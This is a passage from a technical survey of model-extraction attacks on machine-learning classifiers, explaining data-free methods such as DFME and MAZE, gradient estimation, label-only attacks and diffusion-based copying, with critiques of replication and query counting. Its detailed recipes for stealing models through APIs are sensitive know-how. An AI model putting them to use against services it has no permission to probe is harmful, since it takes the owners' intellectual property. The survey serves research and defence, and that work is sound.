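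The real data served a different purpose in each of these attacks. DatumBox's outputs for 100 real tweets were the surrogate's only source of information about the target, and the GAN only generated more examples from them. MalGAN needed malware to alter and harmless programs to train the surrogate on what the detector accepted. In the attacks with proxy photographs, the real pictures kept the generator's output close to natural images, and variety seems to have mattered more than quantity. Sun and colleagues saw little change between 1,000 and 5,000 photographs, while Black-Box Ripper lost nine points of accuracy when its proxy data shrank from 90 classes to six. MAZE-PD's examples came from the target's own training data and mainly reduced the number of queries needed. Copying a GAN required no real data, but adding some corrected errors that the copy would otherwise have inherited from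 the target.

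## Generating queries with no data at all

An attacker without any real examples of the target's task can still query the target with random noise, but whether this works depends on the task. Noise was enough to copy the house-number classifier of Truong and colleagues fairly well, but on CIFAR-10 it gave a surrogate with 10.0% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. Kariyappa and colleagues also tried noise on CIFAR-10 and reached a normalised accuracy of only 0.11.

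In 2020 both teams published a way to generate more useful inputs, by training a generator to find inputs on which the surrogate and the target disagree, and training the surrogate to agree with the target on them. Kariyappa and colleagues called their method MAZE, which is the attack that MAZE-PD builds on, and Truong and colleagues called theirs DFME, for data-free model extraction. Both adapted the idea from data-free distillation, in which an engineer compresses a network without its original training data. The engineer can compute the network's gradients but an attacker can't, so much of the work in both papers went into getting around this.

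According to Truong's master's thesis, *Protecting Model Confidentiality for Machine Learning as a Service* (2021), DFME assumes that the API answers every query with a probability for each class and does not try to detect attacks. It also assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the target's architecture or training data.

### The disagreement game

The attack involves three networks, of which only two learn. The target V stays as it is, while the generator G and the surrogate S train against each other on a single quantity:

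min over S, max over G of E[L(V(G(z)), S(G(z)))]

Here z is random noise and G(z) is the picture the generator makes from it. L is the disagreement loss, which measures how far the surrogate's output for the picture is from the target's, and E is the average over the noise. Training adjusts the generator's weights to increase this average and the surrogate's weights to reduce it.

Suppose the target gives a generated picture probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck, while the surrogate gives it 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The loss is large, so the picture is useful for training, which moves the surrogate's answer towards the target's. Once the two agree, the surrogate can learn little more from similar pictures. The generator's next update shifts its output towards pictures on which the two models still differ.

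DFME repeats the following round:

1. Draw 256 noise vectors and generate a picture from each.
2. Query the target, compare its answers with the surrogate's, and estimate how the loss would change if each picture changed slightly.
3. Update the generator's weights so that the loss rises.
4. Generate 256 new pictures, query the target and update the surrogate's weights so that the loss falls. Do this five times.
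5. Return to step 1 until the query budget runs out.

The ratio of five surrogate updates to one generator update is a compromise. Training the generator more often produces harder pictures sooner, but Truong and colleagues point out that this is wasteful if the surrogate doesn't train on enough of them. MAZE adds experience replay, which takes computing time but no new queries because the surrogate trains again on stored pictures and answers from earlier rounds.

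The set-up resembles a GAN, with the surrogate and the target together replacing the discriminator. An ordinary GAN's generator imitates a fixed collection of real data, but here the most useful pictures change whenever the surrogate learns something. Truong and colleagues describe their generator as chasing "a moving target". If the surrogate matched the target on every input, the loss would be zero whatever the generator produced.

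The generated pictures therefore don't need to look like recognizable objects. Truong and colleagues published four pictures from near the end of an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier and saw no similarity to the classifier's training photographs. These pictures look less like real images than Black-Box Ripper's altered cats and dogs do, because their generator never trained on real photographs.

The loss also doesn't require the pictures to cover every class, so a generator could keep producing inputs from the few classes where disagreement is greatest. Some later methods add a second term to prevent this. For example, *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) uses a term that favours batches whose average prediction is spread evenly over the classes.

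### Estimating a gradient through the target

To update the surrogate, the attacker can treat the target's output for a picture as a fixed label and compute the gradient in the usual way, because that output doesn't depend on the surrogate's weights. Updating the generator is harder. Changing its weights changes the picture, which changes the outputs of both models, and the attacker can calculate how the surrogate's output would change but not how the target's would.

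The remedy is zeroth-order gradient estimation, which estimates the slope of a function from its values at nearby points. An attacker could in principle apply it to the generator's weights, altering them slightly and observing the effect on the loss. But a generator may have millions of weights, and the number of queries needed for a good estimate grows with the number of values to estimate. Kariyappa and colleagues estimate the slope at the picture instead. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, or 3,072 values. The attacker owns the generator, so ordinary backpropagation can then work out how each weight affects those values. The chain rule combines the two:

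gradient of L for the weights = (gradient of x for the weights) × (gradient of L for x)

The first factor is exact, and only the second needs an estimate. Both attacks get it by the method of forward differences:

estimated gradient of L for x = (1/m) · Σ d · [(L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)) / ε] · uᵢ

The picture x has d values, and each uᵢ is a random direction of length 1. The step ε is 0.001 in both attacks. The sum runs over m directions, each of which requires one extra query per picture.

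If a picture has only two values, then d = 2. Suppose the loss at that picture is 1 and its true gradient is (3, 4). A step of 0.001 in the direction (1, 0) raises the loss to 1.003, so the slope in that direction is 3 and the estimate is 2 × 3 × (1, 0) = (6, 0). A step of the same size in the direction (0, 1) raises the loss to 1.004 and gives (0, 8). The average of the two estimates is (3, 4), the true gradient. The factor d is needed because each step measures only one component of the gradient. With random directions the average is rarely exact, but it gets closer as m grows.

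A single estimate can be far off, but if the step is small enough, it points in a direction where the loss rises, whichever random direction is chosen. In the example, a step in the direction (−1, 0) lowers the loss to 0.997. The slope is −3, so the estimate is 2 × (−3) × (−1, 0), which is (6, 0) again.

DFME uses only one random direction per picture. Each picture has 3,072 values, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√3072, or 0.018, compared with 1 for a perfect estimate. Truong and colleagues tested whether such a poor estimate helped by reversing it at random half the time. The surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 then never rose above 20%. A very inaccurate estimate is therefore enough, as long as it points less than 90° away from the true gradient. The errors probably cancel partly, because each update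 averages over 256 pictures with different random directions and the attack makes thousands of updates.

More directions give better estimates, but leave fewer queries for everything else. Truong and colleagues recorded how many queries their attack needed to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Directions per picture (m) | Queries to reach 85% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.04 million |
| 3 | 10.02 million |
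| 5 | 16.33 million |
| 8 | 13.80 million |
| 10 | 20.00 million |

Eight directions did better than five, so chance clearly affects these numbers, but using few directions still generally worked better. MAZE uses ten, and according to Truong and colleagues, its inventors reported that it failed to learn on CIFAR-10 with very few directions.

Some services return an explanation with each prediction, which an attacker can use instead of estimating the gradient. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) assumes a target that reports how strongly each pixel affects the probability of each class. With these slopes, the attacker can calculate the generator's gradient exactly and without the extra queries. After 20 million queries, the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.3%, compared with 80.6% in the paper's own runs of DFME. The gap was larger after one million queries, at 72.1% against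 33.6%. Forward differences therefore work, but they waste much of the query budget. On house numbers, where DFME already did well, the exact gradients made no difference.

The estimate also depends on sending very precise inputs. The generator's last operation squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, and DFME applies its small steps just before that operation so that no query leaves the permitted range. A step of length 0.001 spread over 3,072 values changes each by about 0.00002. On this scale, the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file are about 0.008 apart, which is roughly 400 times larger. If a service accepted only such files, rounding errors would be much larger than the differences the attack tries to measure, and the attacker would need larger steps and get cruder estimates. Attacks that solve for a ReLU network's weights have the same problem.

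### Why the choice of loss matters

MAZE measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual loss in distillation. If V₁, V₂ and so on are the target's probabilities and S₁, S₂ and so on are the surrogate's, it is

L_KL = V₁ ln(V₁/S₁) + V₂ ln(V₂/S₂) + …

DFME uses the l1 distance between logits, which is the sum of the absolute differences. With v₁, v₂ and so on for the target's logits and s₁, s₂ and so on for the surrogate's, it is

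L_l1 = |v₁ − s₁| + |v₂ − s₂| + …

Replacing KL divergence with the l1 distance raised DFME's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 84.7% to 95.2% on house numbers.

Truong and colleagues attribute the improvement to avoiding vanishing gradients. The next table illustrates the problem for a picture to which the target gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In the second row, the surrogate's probabilities are ten times closer to the target's than in the first. The slopes measure how much each loss changes as each of the surrogate's three logits changes.

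| Surrogate's probabilities | KL loss | KL slopes | l1 loss | l1 slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.0227 | −0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.62 | −1, 1, 1 |
| 0.69, 0.205, 0.105 | 0.00025 | −0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.068 | −1, 1, 1 |

As the surrogate improves, the KL slopes shrink in proportion to the remaining gap, while the l1 slopes keep their size until the gap closes. The shrinking is less of a problem for the surrogate, which needs only small corrections when it is nearly right, than for the generator. The generator's gradient sums the differences in how the two models' logits respond to the image over all classes. The l1 distance multiplies each difference by 1 or −1, while the KL divergence multiplies it by a number that goes to zero as the models converge. A generator trained on KL divergence therefore gets less and less guidance just when disagreements become hard to find. GANs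 have a similar problem when the discriminator becomes too good.

Truong and colleagues support this with a derivation, which they acknowledge isn't a rigorous proof. They also measured the gradients with respect to the pictures during the attack, and these shrank much more under KL divergence. Miura and colleagues' experiments with explanations are further evidence. A surrogate trained with KL divergence reached 72.1% on CIFAR-10 whether the attacker had exact gradients or estimates. Better estimates couldn't help because the exact gradients were themselves too small to be useful.

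### Recovering the logits

The l1 distance requires the target's logits, but most APIs return probabilities, which stay the same if a constant is added to every logit. DFME assumes that the true logits average zero, so it takes the logarithm of each probability and subtracts the mean of the logarithms.

For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the logarithms are −0.357, −1.609 and −2.303, and their mean is −1.423. Subtracting the mean from each gives logits of about 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. Applying the softmax to these logits recovers the original probabilities.

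The method would fail on a network whose true logits were 12, 11 and 10, because it would return 1, 0 and −1. But trained classifiers apparently don't produce logits like these. Truong and colleagues tested three architectures and found that the true logits averaged within 0.00002 of zero, so the recovered logits were accurate, while plain log-probabilities were off by 3.9 to 5.0 on average.

This correction matters a great deal for CIFAR-10. Without it, the surrogate's accuracy was 73.2%, lower than with KL divergence. The uncorrected values contain a shift that differs for each image, which the surrogate also has to learn. For house numbers, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point without the correction.

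However, the l1 distance gives unlikely classes as much weight as likely ones. If the target gives a class a probability of one in a million and the surrogate gives it two in a million, the log-probabilities differ by 0.69, as much as they would for 0.4 and 0.8. The attacker therefore needs an API that returns tiny probabilities accurately. If the API rounds a probability to zero, its logarithm is undefined, and the attacker would have to substitute a guess.

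### The cost of a round

In each round, the generator update sends the target two batches of 256 pictures, one as generated and one with the small step added. The five surrogate updates send one batch each. The total is

256 × (2 + 5) = 1,792 queries

Of these queries, 1,280 (71%) train the surrogate directly. With ten directions instead of one, a round would take 4,096 queries, and 31% of them would train the surrogate directly.

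A budget of 20 million queries allows about 11,160 rounds, in which the surrogate trains on about 14.3 million generated pictures. The budget equals 400 queries for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, but the surrogate's training workload is much closer to the target's, which was 200 passes over those images, or 10 million examples counting repetitions. The target's owner could reuse the same images, though, while DFME uses each picture once and has to query the target for the next one. MAZE reduces this waste through experience replay, which trains the surrogate again on earlier pictures.

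At Google's minimum price in 2016, 20 million queries would have cost $10,000. With a free allowance of a thousand queries a day, they would have taken almost 55 years. Truong and colleagues therefore consider the attack a greater threat to models that run on users' own devices, where queries are typically free and unlimited. But Truong notes in his thesis that whoever controls the device could read the model directly from memory unless something protects it, such as a sealed-off area of the processor. Data-free extraction would therefore be most useful against a model with that kind of protection.

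### How close the copies came

Truong and colleagues attacked two ResNet-34 classifiers, using a smaller ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The table gives the surrogates' accuracy on real test images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20 million queries | House numbers, 2 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| DFME | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| DFME with KL divergence | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| DFME with uncorrected log-probabilities | 73.2% | 94.4% |
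| MAZE, as reproduced by Truong and colleagues | 45.6% | 91.1% |

DFME's normalised accuracy was 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on house numbers. The CIFAR-10 result is stronger evidence that the disagreement game works, because random noise alone had taught the surrogate nothing there. On house numbers, noise had already given 84.1% accuracy, and the generator did hardly better with KL divergence. Raising the query budget by half, to 30 million, increased accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to 89.9%.

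Real pictures are far more efficient when the attacker can get them. The same team's surrogate trained on CIFAR-100 photographs was more accurate, at 93.5%, and needed at most 50,000 distinct pictures, a four-hundredth of DFME's query budget. The data-free attack makes sense only against a target whose task has no suitable public images, and both test tasks have plenty. Truong and colleagues argue that the most valuable models are often trained on data that outsiders can't easily match. That is plausible, but tests on CIFAR-10 and house numbers don't show how well the attack would work on, say, medical scans.

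The results also don't establish the surrogate's fidelity. Truong and colleagues aim to match the target's predictions, but they report only accuracy on the true labels. A surrogate with 88.1% accuracy and a target with 95.5% could agree on anywhere from 83.6% to 92.6% of test pictures. That range is too wide to show whether the surrogate could stand in for the target when preparing adversarial examples.

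### Two disputed results

Kariyappa and colleagues reported much better results for MAZE than the 45.6% in the table. On CIFAR-10, their surrogate reached 89.85% accuracy compared with the target's 92.26%, a normalised accuracy of 0.97. The lowest normalised accuracy across their four image classifiers was 0.91 in the preprint and 0.90 in the 2021 conference version. Knockoff Nets ranged from 0.52 to 0.97 in the same tests.

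Truong and colleagues could not reproduce this. Working from the paper's description, they reached a normalised accuracy of at most 0.48 on CIFAR-10. They say the MAZE team declined to share its code, but a version of the MAZE paper links to public code.

The MAZE team attacked a ResNet-20, which is smaller and less accurate than Truong's ResNet-34, and used a default budget of 30 million queries instead of 20 million. The larger budget probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.48 and 0.97, since extra queries added little to DFME's accuracy. The smaller target may have been easier to copy. The reproduction also worked well on house numbers, with a normalised accuracy of 0.95, so Truong and colleagues presumably understood the method as a whole. The most likely explanation seems to be a setting that matters for CIFAR-10 but is missing from the description, or one that suits one target and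 not the other. This evidence doesn't settle whether the 0.97 figure is correct.

DFME's main result has not fully replicated either. Miura and colleagues built on its published code and used the same architectures and settings. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, they got a mean accuracy of 80.6% after 20 million queries, whereas Truong and colleagues reported 88.1%. On house numbers, Miura and colleagues got 92.5%, which is 0.98 of their target model's accuracy and close to the original result.

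Even the 80.6% mean is generous, because it excludes failed runs. In a few of Miura and colleagues' runs the surrogate didn't learn at all, so they restarted any run that was still below 40% after 10 million queries, and they didn't count the failed runs' queries toward the budget. Truong and colleagues describe their surrogate as reaching "as high as 88.1%", which may mean they reported their best run. But the l1 distance still outperformed KL divergence when the runs were repeated, with 80.6% against 72.1% on CIFAR-10 and 92.5% against 89.7% on house numbers.

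### Tuning and stopping without real data

The query budgets in both DFME tests exclude the queries used to choose the learning rates, the size of the small step and the balance between generator and surrogate updates. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this omission and say that early experiments suggested the results were sensitive to these choices. An attacker who tried five settings at full length on CIFAR-10 would send 100 million queries, which would cost $50,000 at the price used above.

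Even with more queries, the attacker would still have to recognise which setting worked best. Researchers measure this on real test images, and Kariyappa and colleagues state that they assume such a test set to report their results. An attacker with no real data can test only on generated pictures, which the generator makes to expose disagreement between the copy and the original, so agreement on them is weak evidence of accuracy on photographs. The rule that Miura and colleagues used to restart failed runs also relied on real test images, so an attacker without such images couldn't have applied it. Even a set of real labelled pictures too small to train on would therefore be valuable to an attacker.

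The same difficulty arises within a single run. Every time the generator changes, the surrogate trains on a different kind of image, and its accuracy on real images can rise or fall. Nguyen and colleagues showed this in a later attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels. The surrogate's accuracy was 51.43% if the attack stopped after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% if it stopped after 8.8 million. Without real images, the attacker can't tell which of the two copies to keep. Published accuracies for data-free attacks therefore reflect good settings and a well-chosen stopping point, and a model's owner can treat them as closer to a best case than to a typical one.

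### Spending fewer queries on the generator

The generator's early rounds are an obvious place to save queries. The generator starts with random weights and produces something close to noise. The surrogate is also untrained, so its disagreement with the target is a poor guide to which pictures are useful. Truong and colleagues therefore suspect that inaccurate gradients, which take fewer queries to estimate, are good enough at this stage. They suggest training a rough surrogate on whatever real pictures are available, even unrelated ones, and then using the generator to improve it. The attack would no longer be data-free, but few attackers have a reason to care about that.

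Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, call the early waste the "cold start" problem and avoid it by starting from a pretrained diffusion model, the same kind of image generator as Stable Diffusion. They put the waste at thousands of queries. That is a tiny share of a 20-million-query budget, so the saving matters mainly for attacks that already use far fewer queries for other reasons.

The largest saving came from giving up forward differences. According to Nguyen and colleagues, many later attacks train the generator using the surrogate instead of the target, so they can compute every gradient without a query. One approach trains several surrogates at once and directs the generator towards pictures on which they disagree, since at least one of them must then disagree with the target. Giving up forward differences also removes DFME's dependence on soft labels. As *CaBaGe* (2024) points out,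 DFME does poorly when the target returns only labels. A step of 0.001 almost never changes the label, so comparing the responses to the two queries usually gives no information about the target.

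## Copying with labels only and with fewer queries

DFME needs the target's full probabilities and millions of queries, which makes it hard to use against a service that returns only labels and charges for each query. Later attacks have largely removed the need for probabilities, but reducing the number of queries has proved harder, at least for attackers who train a generator from scratch.

### Why labels break the gradient estimate

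DFME moves a picture by a step of 0.001 and compares the target's outputs before and after. Suppose the target's probability for "cat" rises from 0.6650 to 0.6652. With soft labels, the attacker divides the difference by the step and gets a slope of 0.2. With hard labels, both outputs are "cat", so the estimated slope is zero. If the step crosses the decision boundary, the label flips, the probability appears to drop from 1 to 0, and the estimated slope is −1,000. The estimate is therefore zero almost everywhere and very large at a few points, which gives the generator nothing useful to learn from.

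Most later attacks avoid the problem by training the generator on the surrogate's gradients instead of the target's. In DFME, this change would directly eliminate only 512 of the 1,792 queries in each round, or 29%. Any larger reduction has to come from generating more useful images or using each of the target's answers more than once.

*DaST* (2020), which appeared in the same year as MAZE and DFME, uses the surrogate in place of the target to train its generator. The generator receives random numbers and a requested label, and is meant to produce a picture that the target puts in that class, so that the queries cover every class. Training it directly would require the target's gradients, so DaST checks whether the surrogate assigns the requested label, on the grounds that the surrogate's outputs gradually approach the target's. The generator's early guidance is poor because an untrained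 surrogate can't predict which pictures the target would label as trucks, for example.

According to *Back in Black* (2021), DaST's surrogates produced better adversarial examples than baseline surrogates did against models for MNIST and CIFAR-10. When a competing team, Zhang, Li and colleagues, reran DaST in *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack*, the losses of both networks swung sharply, the surrogate's accuracy stayed around 10%, and its adversarial examples became less successful as training went on. In their tests of DFME, the surrogate's loss stayed near zero while its accuracy stopped improving, which suggests that the generator kept producing pictures on which the surrogate already matched the target model.

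### Generators that don't look for disagreement

Zhang's team blamed the contest between the two networks and removed it. In their 2022 attack, each round starts with a new generator, which only has to produce pictures that the surrogate assigns to randomly chosen classes, with the pictures spread evenly across all classes. The target then labels the pictures, and the surrogate trains on those labels. A picture counts twice in the surrogate's loss if the two models label it differently.

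60,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels produced a surrogate with 61.9% accuracy. The surrogate's adversarial examples fooled the target 98.0% of the time, so a surrogate can be very useful for attacks even if it often misclassifies ordinary pictures. DFME needed far more queries for a similar success rate, but how many more is unclear because the paper gives DFME's budget as 4 million in a graph and 400 million in the text.

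Zhang and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed one at a time. Removing the class-balancing term lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.26% to 93.78%, and removing either of the extra terms in the surrogate's loss lowered it by less. DFME reached only about 42% with the same budget of 250,000 queries, so most of the improvement probably came from changing the generator's objective.

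Another 2022 attack, DFMS-HL, also avoids the contest but keeps a discriminator. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, start with proxy photographs or with 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles on plain backgrounds. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Train an ordinary GAN on these pictures.
2. Train a first surrogate on the target's labels for a mixture of starting pictures and GAN pictures.
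3. Retrain the generator to produce pictures that the discriminator accepts and that the surrogate spreads evenly over the classes.
4. Train a new surrogate on the target's labels for the improved pictures.
5. Update the generator and the surrogate in turn until the queries run out.

Steps 2 and 4 take 50,000 queries each, and the CIFAR-10 experiments allowed another 8 million for step 5.

The class-balancing loss uses the surrogate's average probability for each class over a batch. If α₁, α₂ and so on are these averages, it is

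L_div = α₁ ln α₁ + α₂ ln α₂ + …

Suppose a batch contains three pictures and the classes are cat, dog and truck. If the surrogate gives every picture a probability of 1 for cat, the average probabilities are 1, 0 and 0, and the loss is 0. If it gives the first picture a probability of 1 for cat, the second for dog and the third for truck, each average is 1/3 and the loss falls to −1.10, the lowest possible value. The loss would also be −1.10 if the surrogate gave each picture a probability of 1/3 for every class, so it rewards variety across the batch but doesn't require any single picture to be clear. Adding this loss raised the surrogate's accuracy by about six points in the experiments. Without it, the GAN produced very few pictures of some classes.

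Starting only from drawn shapes and using only the target's labels, the surrogate reached 84.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.59% for the target. On a smaller target, an earlier label-only method, ZSDB3KD, reached 59.46% with 4 billion queries, while DFMS-HL reached 67.03% with about a five-hundredth as many.

The shapes worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The surrogate reached 43.56% accuracy, compared with the target's 78.52%. It reached 72.83% when the attack used CIFAR-10 photographs instead of shapes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same original collection, so few real attackers would have proxy data this good, although Sanyal and colleagues describe the attack's proxy data as potentially unrelated to the task. Attackers who did have such data might not need a generator, since Oliynyk and colleagues reached about 90% fidelity on CIFAR-10 by sending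 45,000 related photographs directly.

### Two surrogates instead of one

Two attacks from 2023, DisGUIDE and the method of *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, returned to looking for disagreement, but between two of the attacker's own surrogates, both trained on the target's answers. When the surrogates disagree on a picture, at least one of them is wrong. According to *CaBaGe*, DisGUIDE's generator maximises the standard deviation of the surrogates' predictions, along with a term for class balance.

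The method can miss cases where both surrogates give the same wrong answer. Both learn from the same pictures, so they may well share some errors, and the generator is not trained to produce pictures that would reveal them.

Like MAZE, DisGUIDE trains again on stored pictures and answers. Its two surrogates together reached 94.02% accuracy when copying a CIFAR-10 classifier with 20 million soft labels, and 87.93% with 8 million hard labels.

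### Eight generators and a better memory

*CaBaGe* (2024), partly by the same researchers, builds on DisGUIDE and changes three things:

- Eight generators share the work, each producing an eighth of every batch. If one produces too many cats, the others can compensate.
- The attacker generates 1,000 pictures and sends only 250, choosing equal numbers from each class where possible and preferring those on which the surrogates disagree most.
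- The memory of earlier answers has a separate section for each class. When a section fills up, pictures that the surrogates find easy are the likeliest to go.

The surrogates train on 12 batches from memory for every new batch they get from the target. The attacker also doesn't need to know how many classes the target has. Each time the target returns a new label, the attacker adds an output for it to the surrogates.

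The improvement over DisGUIDE was largest on CIFAR-100, where *CaBaGe* needed 2.43 million soft labels to match the accuracy DisGUIDE reached with 10 million. With 10 million, *CaBaGe* reached 75.96%, which is 98% of the target's accuracy.

However, much of the advantage at small budgets came from training more often on stored answers. DisGUIDE originally used three batches from memory for each new one. Raising this to 12, with no other change, increased its accuracy from 18.11% to 74.10% against one digit classifier, compared with 86.08% for the complete new method. In another test, on house numbers, the complete method did slightly worse than DisGUIDE with more repetition (84.14% against 88.37%). Repetition requires only computing time, so it is probably the least demanding improvement for an attacker with a small query budget.

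The same paper reports fidelity, which DFME's inventors had not. On CIFAR-100 with soft labels, the surrogate and target agreed on 89.56% of test pictures. The surrogate was right on only 75.96%, so both models gave the same wrong answer on at least 13.6%. The target was wrong on 22.48%, so the surrogate repeated at least 60% of its mistakes. Soft labels on generated pictures can evidently convey a target's mistakes as well as its correct answers. With hard labels, the same calculation shows only that the share was between 27% and 64%. In the label-only experiments of Oliynyk and colleagues, a surrogate trained on the target's own photographs repeated only 21% of the target's mistakes.

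### Comparing the attacks

All the targets in the table are ResNet-34 classifiers for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Starting pictures | Answers | Queries | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | None | Soft | 20 million | 88.1% |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Drawn shapes | Soft | 20 million | 91.24% |
| DisGUIDE | None | Soft | 20 million | 94.02% |
| *CaBaGe* | None | Soft | 20 million | 94.36% |
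| Sanyal and colleagues | Drawn shapes | Hard | 8 million | 84.51% |
| Sanyal and colleagues | 40 classes of CIFAR-100 | Hard | 8 million | 92.06% |
| DisGUIDE | None | Hard | 8 million | 87.93% |
| *CaBaGe* | None | Hard | 8 million | 89.28% |
| DisGUIDE | None | Hard | 250,000 | 18.05% |
| *CaBaGe* | None | Hard | 250,000 | 26.03% |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | Hard | 60,000 | 61.9% |

Hiding the probabilities doesn't stop these attacks, but the table doesn't show how much it hinders them, because the soft-label attacks also had more queries. *CaBaGe* used 10 million queries with both soft and hard labels in its CIFAR-100 experiments, and accuracy was 75.96% with soft labels and 64.45% with hard labels.

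A tight query limit reduced accuracy far more. When the limit fell from 8 million to 250,000 queries, the accuracy of *CaBaGe*'s surrogates dropped from 89.28% to 26.03%. The last row seems to contradict this, since it shows a much better result from fewer queries. The two teams trained their own targets and used different generators, and only one assumed that the attacker knew the number of classes. None of these differences obviously explains a gap of 36 points, and neither team tested the other's method. DisGUIDE and *CaBaGe* also combine two surrogates, which usually improves accuracy a little, so even the rows with equal query limits aren't strictly comparable.

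Researchers don't always count queries in the same way either. IDEAL, a 2023 attack for small query budgets, reported using 250,000 queries on CIFAR-10. *CaBaGe* examined IDEAL's code and found that it sent the target flipped and shifted versions of each generated picture but counted them all as one query. On CIFAR-10 a picture has up to 162 such versions (nine horizontal positions, nine vertical positions and two orientations). With the count corrected, IDEAL's accuracy against the ResNet-34 was 20.40%.

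### Borrowing a generator

All of these attacks train their generators during the attack. Since 2022, attackers have also had access to public image generators that produce convincing images on request. *DiMEx* starts from a generator of this kind. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used Stable Diffusion XL to copy image classifiers and GPT-4 to copy text classifiers. This attack requires knowing what each of the target's classes means, but providers normally publish that information.

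The attacker uses the generator to produce pictures of each class and sends them to the target, discarding any that the target puts in a different class. The remaining pictures tend to be unusually clear, so the attacker adds noise to one picture from each class, a little more each time, until the target classifies it differently. The noisy versions that the target still classified correctly join the training set. Finally, the attacker removes pictures to which the target assigns probabilities that are unusual for their class.

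| Target's task | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 82.6% | 83.7% |
| Skin cancer | 92.3% | 90.1% | 89.2% |
| News topics | 95.5% | 87.2% | 87.7% |
| Film reviews | 86.7% | 80.6% | 86.7% |

For CIFAR-10, the generator produced at most 300 pictures per class, not counting the noisy versions. Accuracy was 13 points lower without the noisy versions. Oliynyk and colleagues used 45,000 diffusion-generated pictures and labels only, and reached 74% to 79% accuracy with a ResNet-18, though their targets were more accurate.

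The skin-cancer result is less impressive than it looks, because the task has only two classes and a surrogate trained on the target's answers to random noise already reached 82.3%. On CIFAR-10, training on noise gave 38.3%, so the generated pictures made a much larger difference there.

The last filtering step compares probabilities, so extraction can't work in quite the same way when the target returns only labels, although Ye and colleagues say it does. With labels only, all the examples in a class would have the same answer, and the filter would remove none of them. The attack might still work without the filter, but the figures above don't show how well.

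Discarding pictures that the target misclassifies also limits what the surrogate can learn. Ye and colleagues argue that the training set still reflects the target's biases, because those pictures are missing from it. But the surrogate never trains on the target's wrong labels, so it can learn about those mistakes only from the gaps in the data. Discarding the pictures therefore suits an attacker who wants accuracy better than one who wants fidelity.

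### What "data-free" means

Unlike the generator in DFME, which is trained without any photographs, a public image generator has been trained on a great many, and Ye and colleagues give this as the reason their attack works. That huge collection probably contains pictures like the target's training data, so the attacker only needs to get the generator to produce such pictures. The surrogate therefore still depends on real data, though someone else collected it.

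To test whether the method works on unfamiliar data, Ye and colleagues built a set of cat, dog and bird images from ten videos, some of which they filmed themselves. The surrogate reached 86.1% accuracy and 88.3% fidelity. The generator's training data presumably didn't include these particular frames, but it certainly included cats, dogs and birds. A better test would be a task that hardly appears on the public internet, such as sorting the faults that one factory's scanner records.

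*CaBaGe* uses the strictest definition of "data-free", under which the attacker knows only the input format and has no comparable data even for testing. Other researchers use the term more loosely. Sanyal and colleagues apply it to an attack that starts from drawn shapes, and their comparison also lists Knockoff Nets as data-free, although that attack sends real photographs. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) counts an attack as data-free if its photographs don't come from the same source as the target's training data. Most of the attacks with proxy data would qualify under that definition.

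The risk to a model's owner depends on what "data-free" means. If the attacker needs no data, every model is exposed, however unusual its task. If the attacker needs public photographs or a public generator, a model's exposure depends on how well these cover its task. Papers would be easier to compare if they stated what real data went into the queries, including the data used to train any pretrained network.

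### Doing without a trained generator

Zhu's team used their broad definition to argue that training a generator is a waste of effort. Their attack, E³, sends the target 100,000 ImageNet photographs and trains a surrogate on the soft labels it returns. Choosing the photographs requires no queries or training. A small language model compares the names of ImageNet's classes with those of the target's classes, and E³ takes more photographs from the ImageNet classes whose names are more similar to the target's.

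The surrogate trains mostly on small crops of the photographs and uses full resolution only near the end. Its training also uses a very high temperature of 1,000, which gives the target's tiny probabilities much more weight. The paper claims to be the first to show that an attacker can apply a temperature without seeing the logits, but Jagielski and colleagues had already shown this in 2019.

The surrogate reached 94.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.94% for the ResNet-34 it copied. The best generator-based attack in the earlier table reached about the same accuracy but used 200 times as many queries. At Google's 2016 price, the queries would have cost $50 instead of $10,000.

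The paper's own comparison with DFME is even more favourable, but less convincing. In Zhu and colleagues' rerun, DFME reached only 31.18% accuracy against this target after 20 million queries. Truong and colleagues reported 88.1% on a similar target, and Miura and colleagues got 80.6% when they repeated the attack. The saving in queries holds whichever figure is right, but the claimed lead of more than 50 points in accuracy depends on the rerun's unusually low result.

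Choosing photographs by class name improved accuracy by only 0.37 points over random ImageNet photographs. Atli and colleagues had also sent 100,000 ImageNet pictures to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and their best surrogate reached 88.2%. The better result is therefore probably due more to the training procedure than to the choice of photographs, although the targets and surrogates also differed. ImageNet contains many cats, dogs, ships and lorries, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work on a task that public photographs don't cover. The attack also relies on soft labels, so a provider could remove much of the information that the high temperature brings out by rounding or hiding small probabilities.

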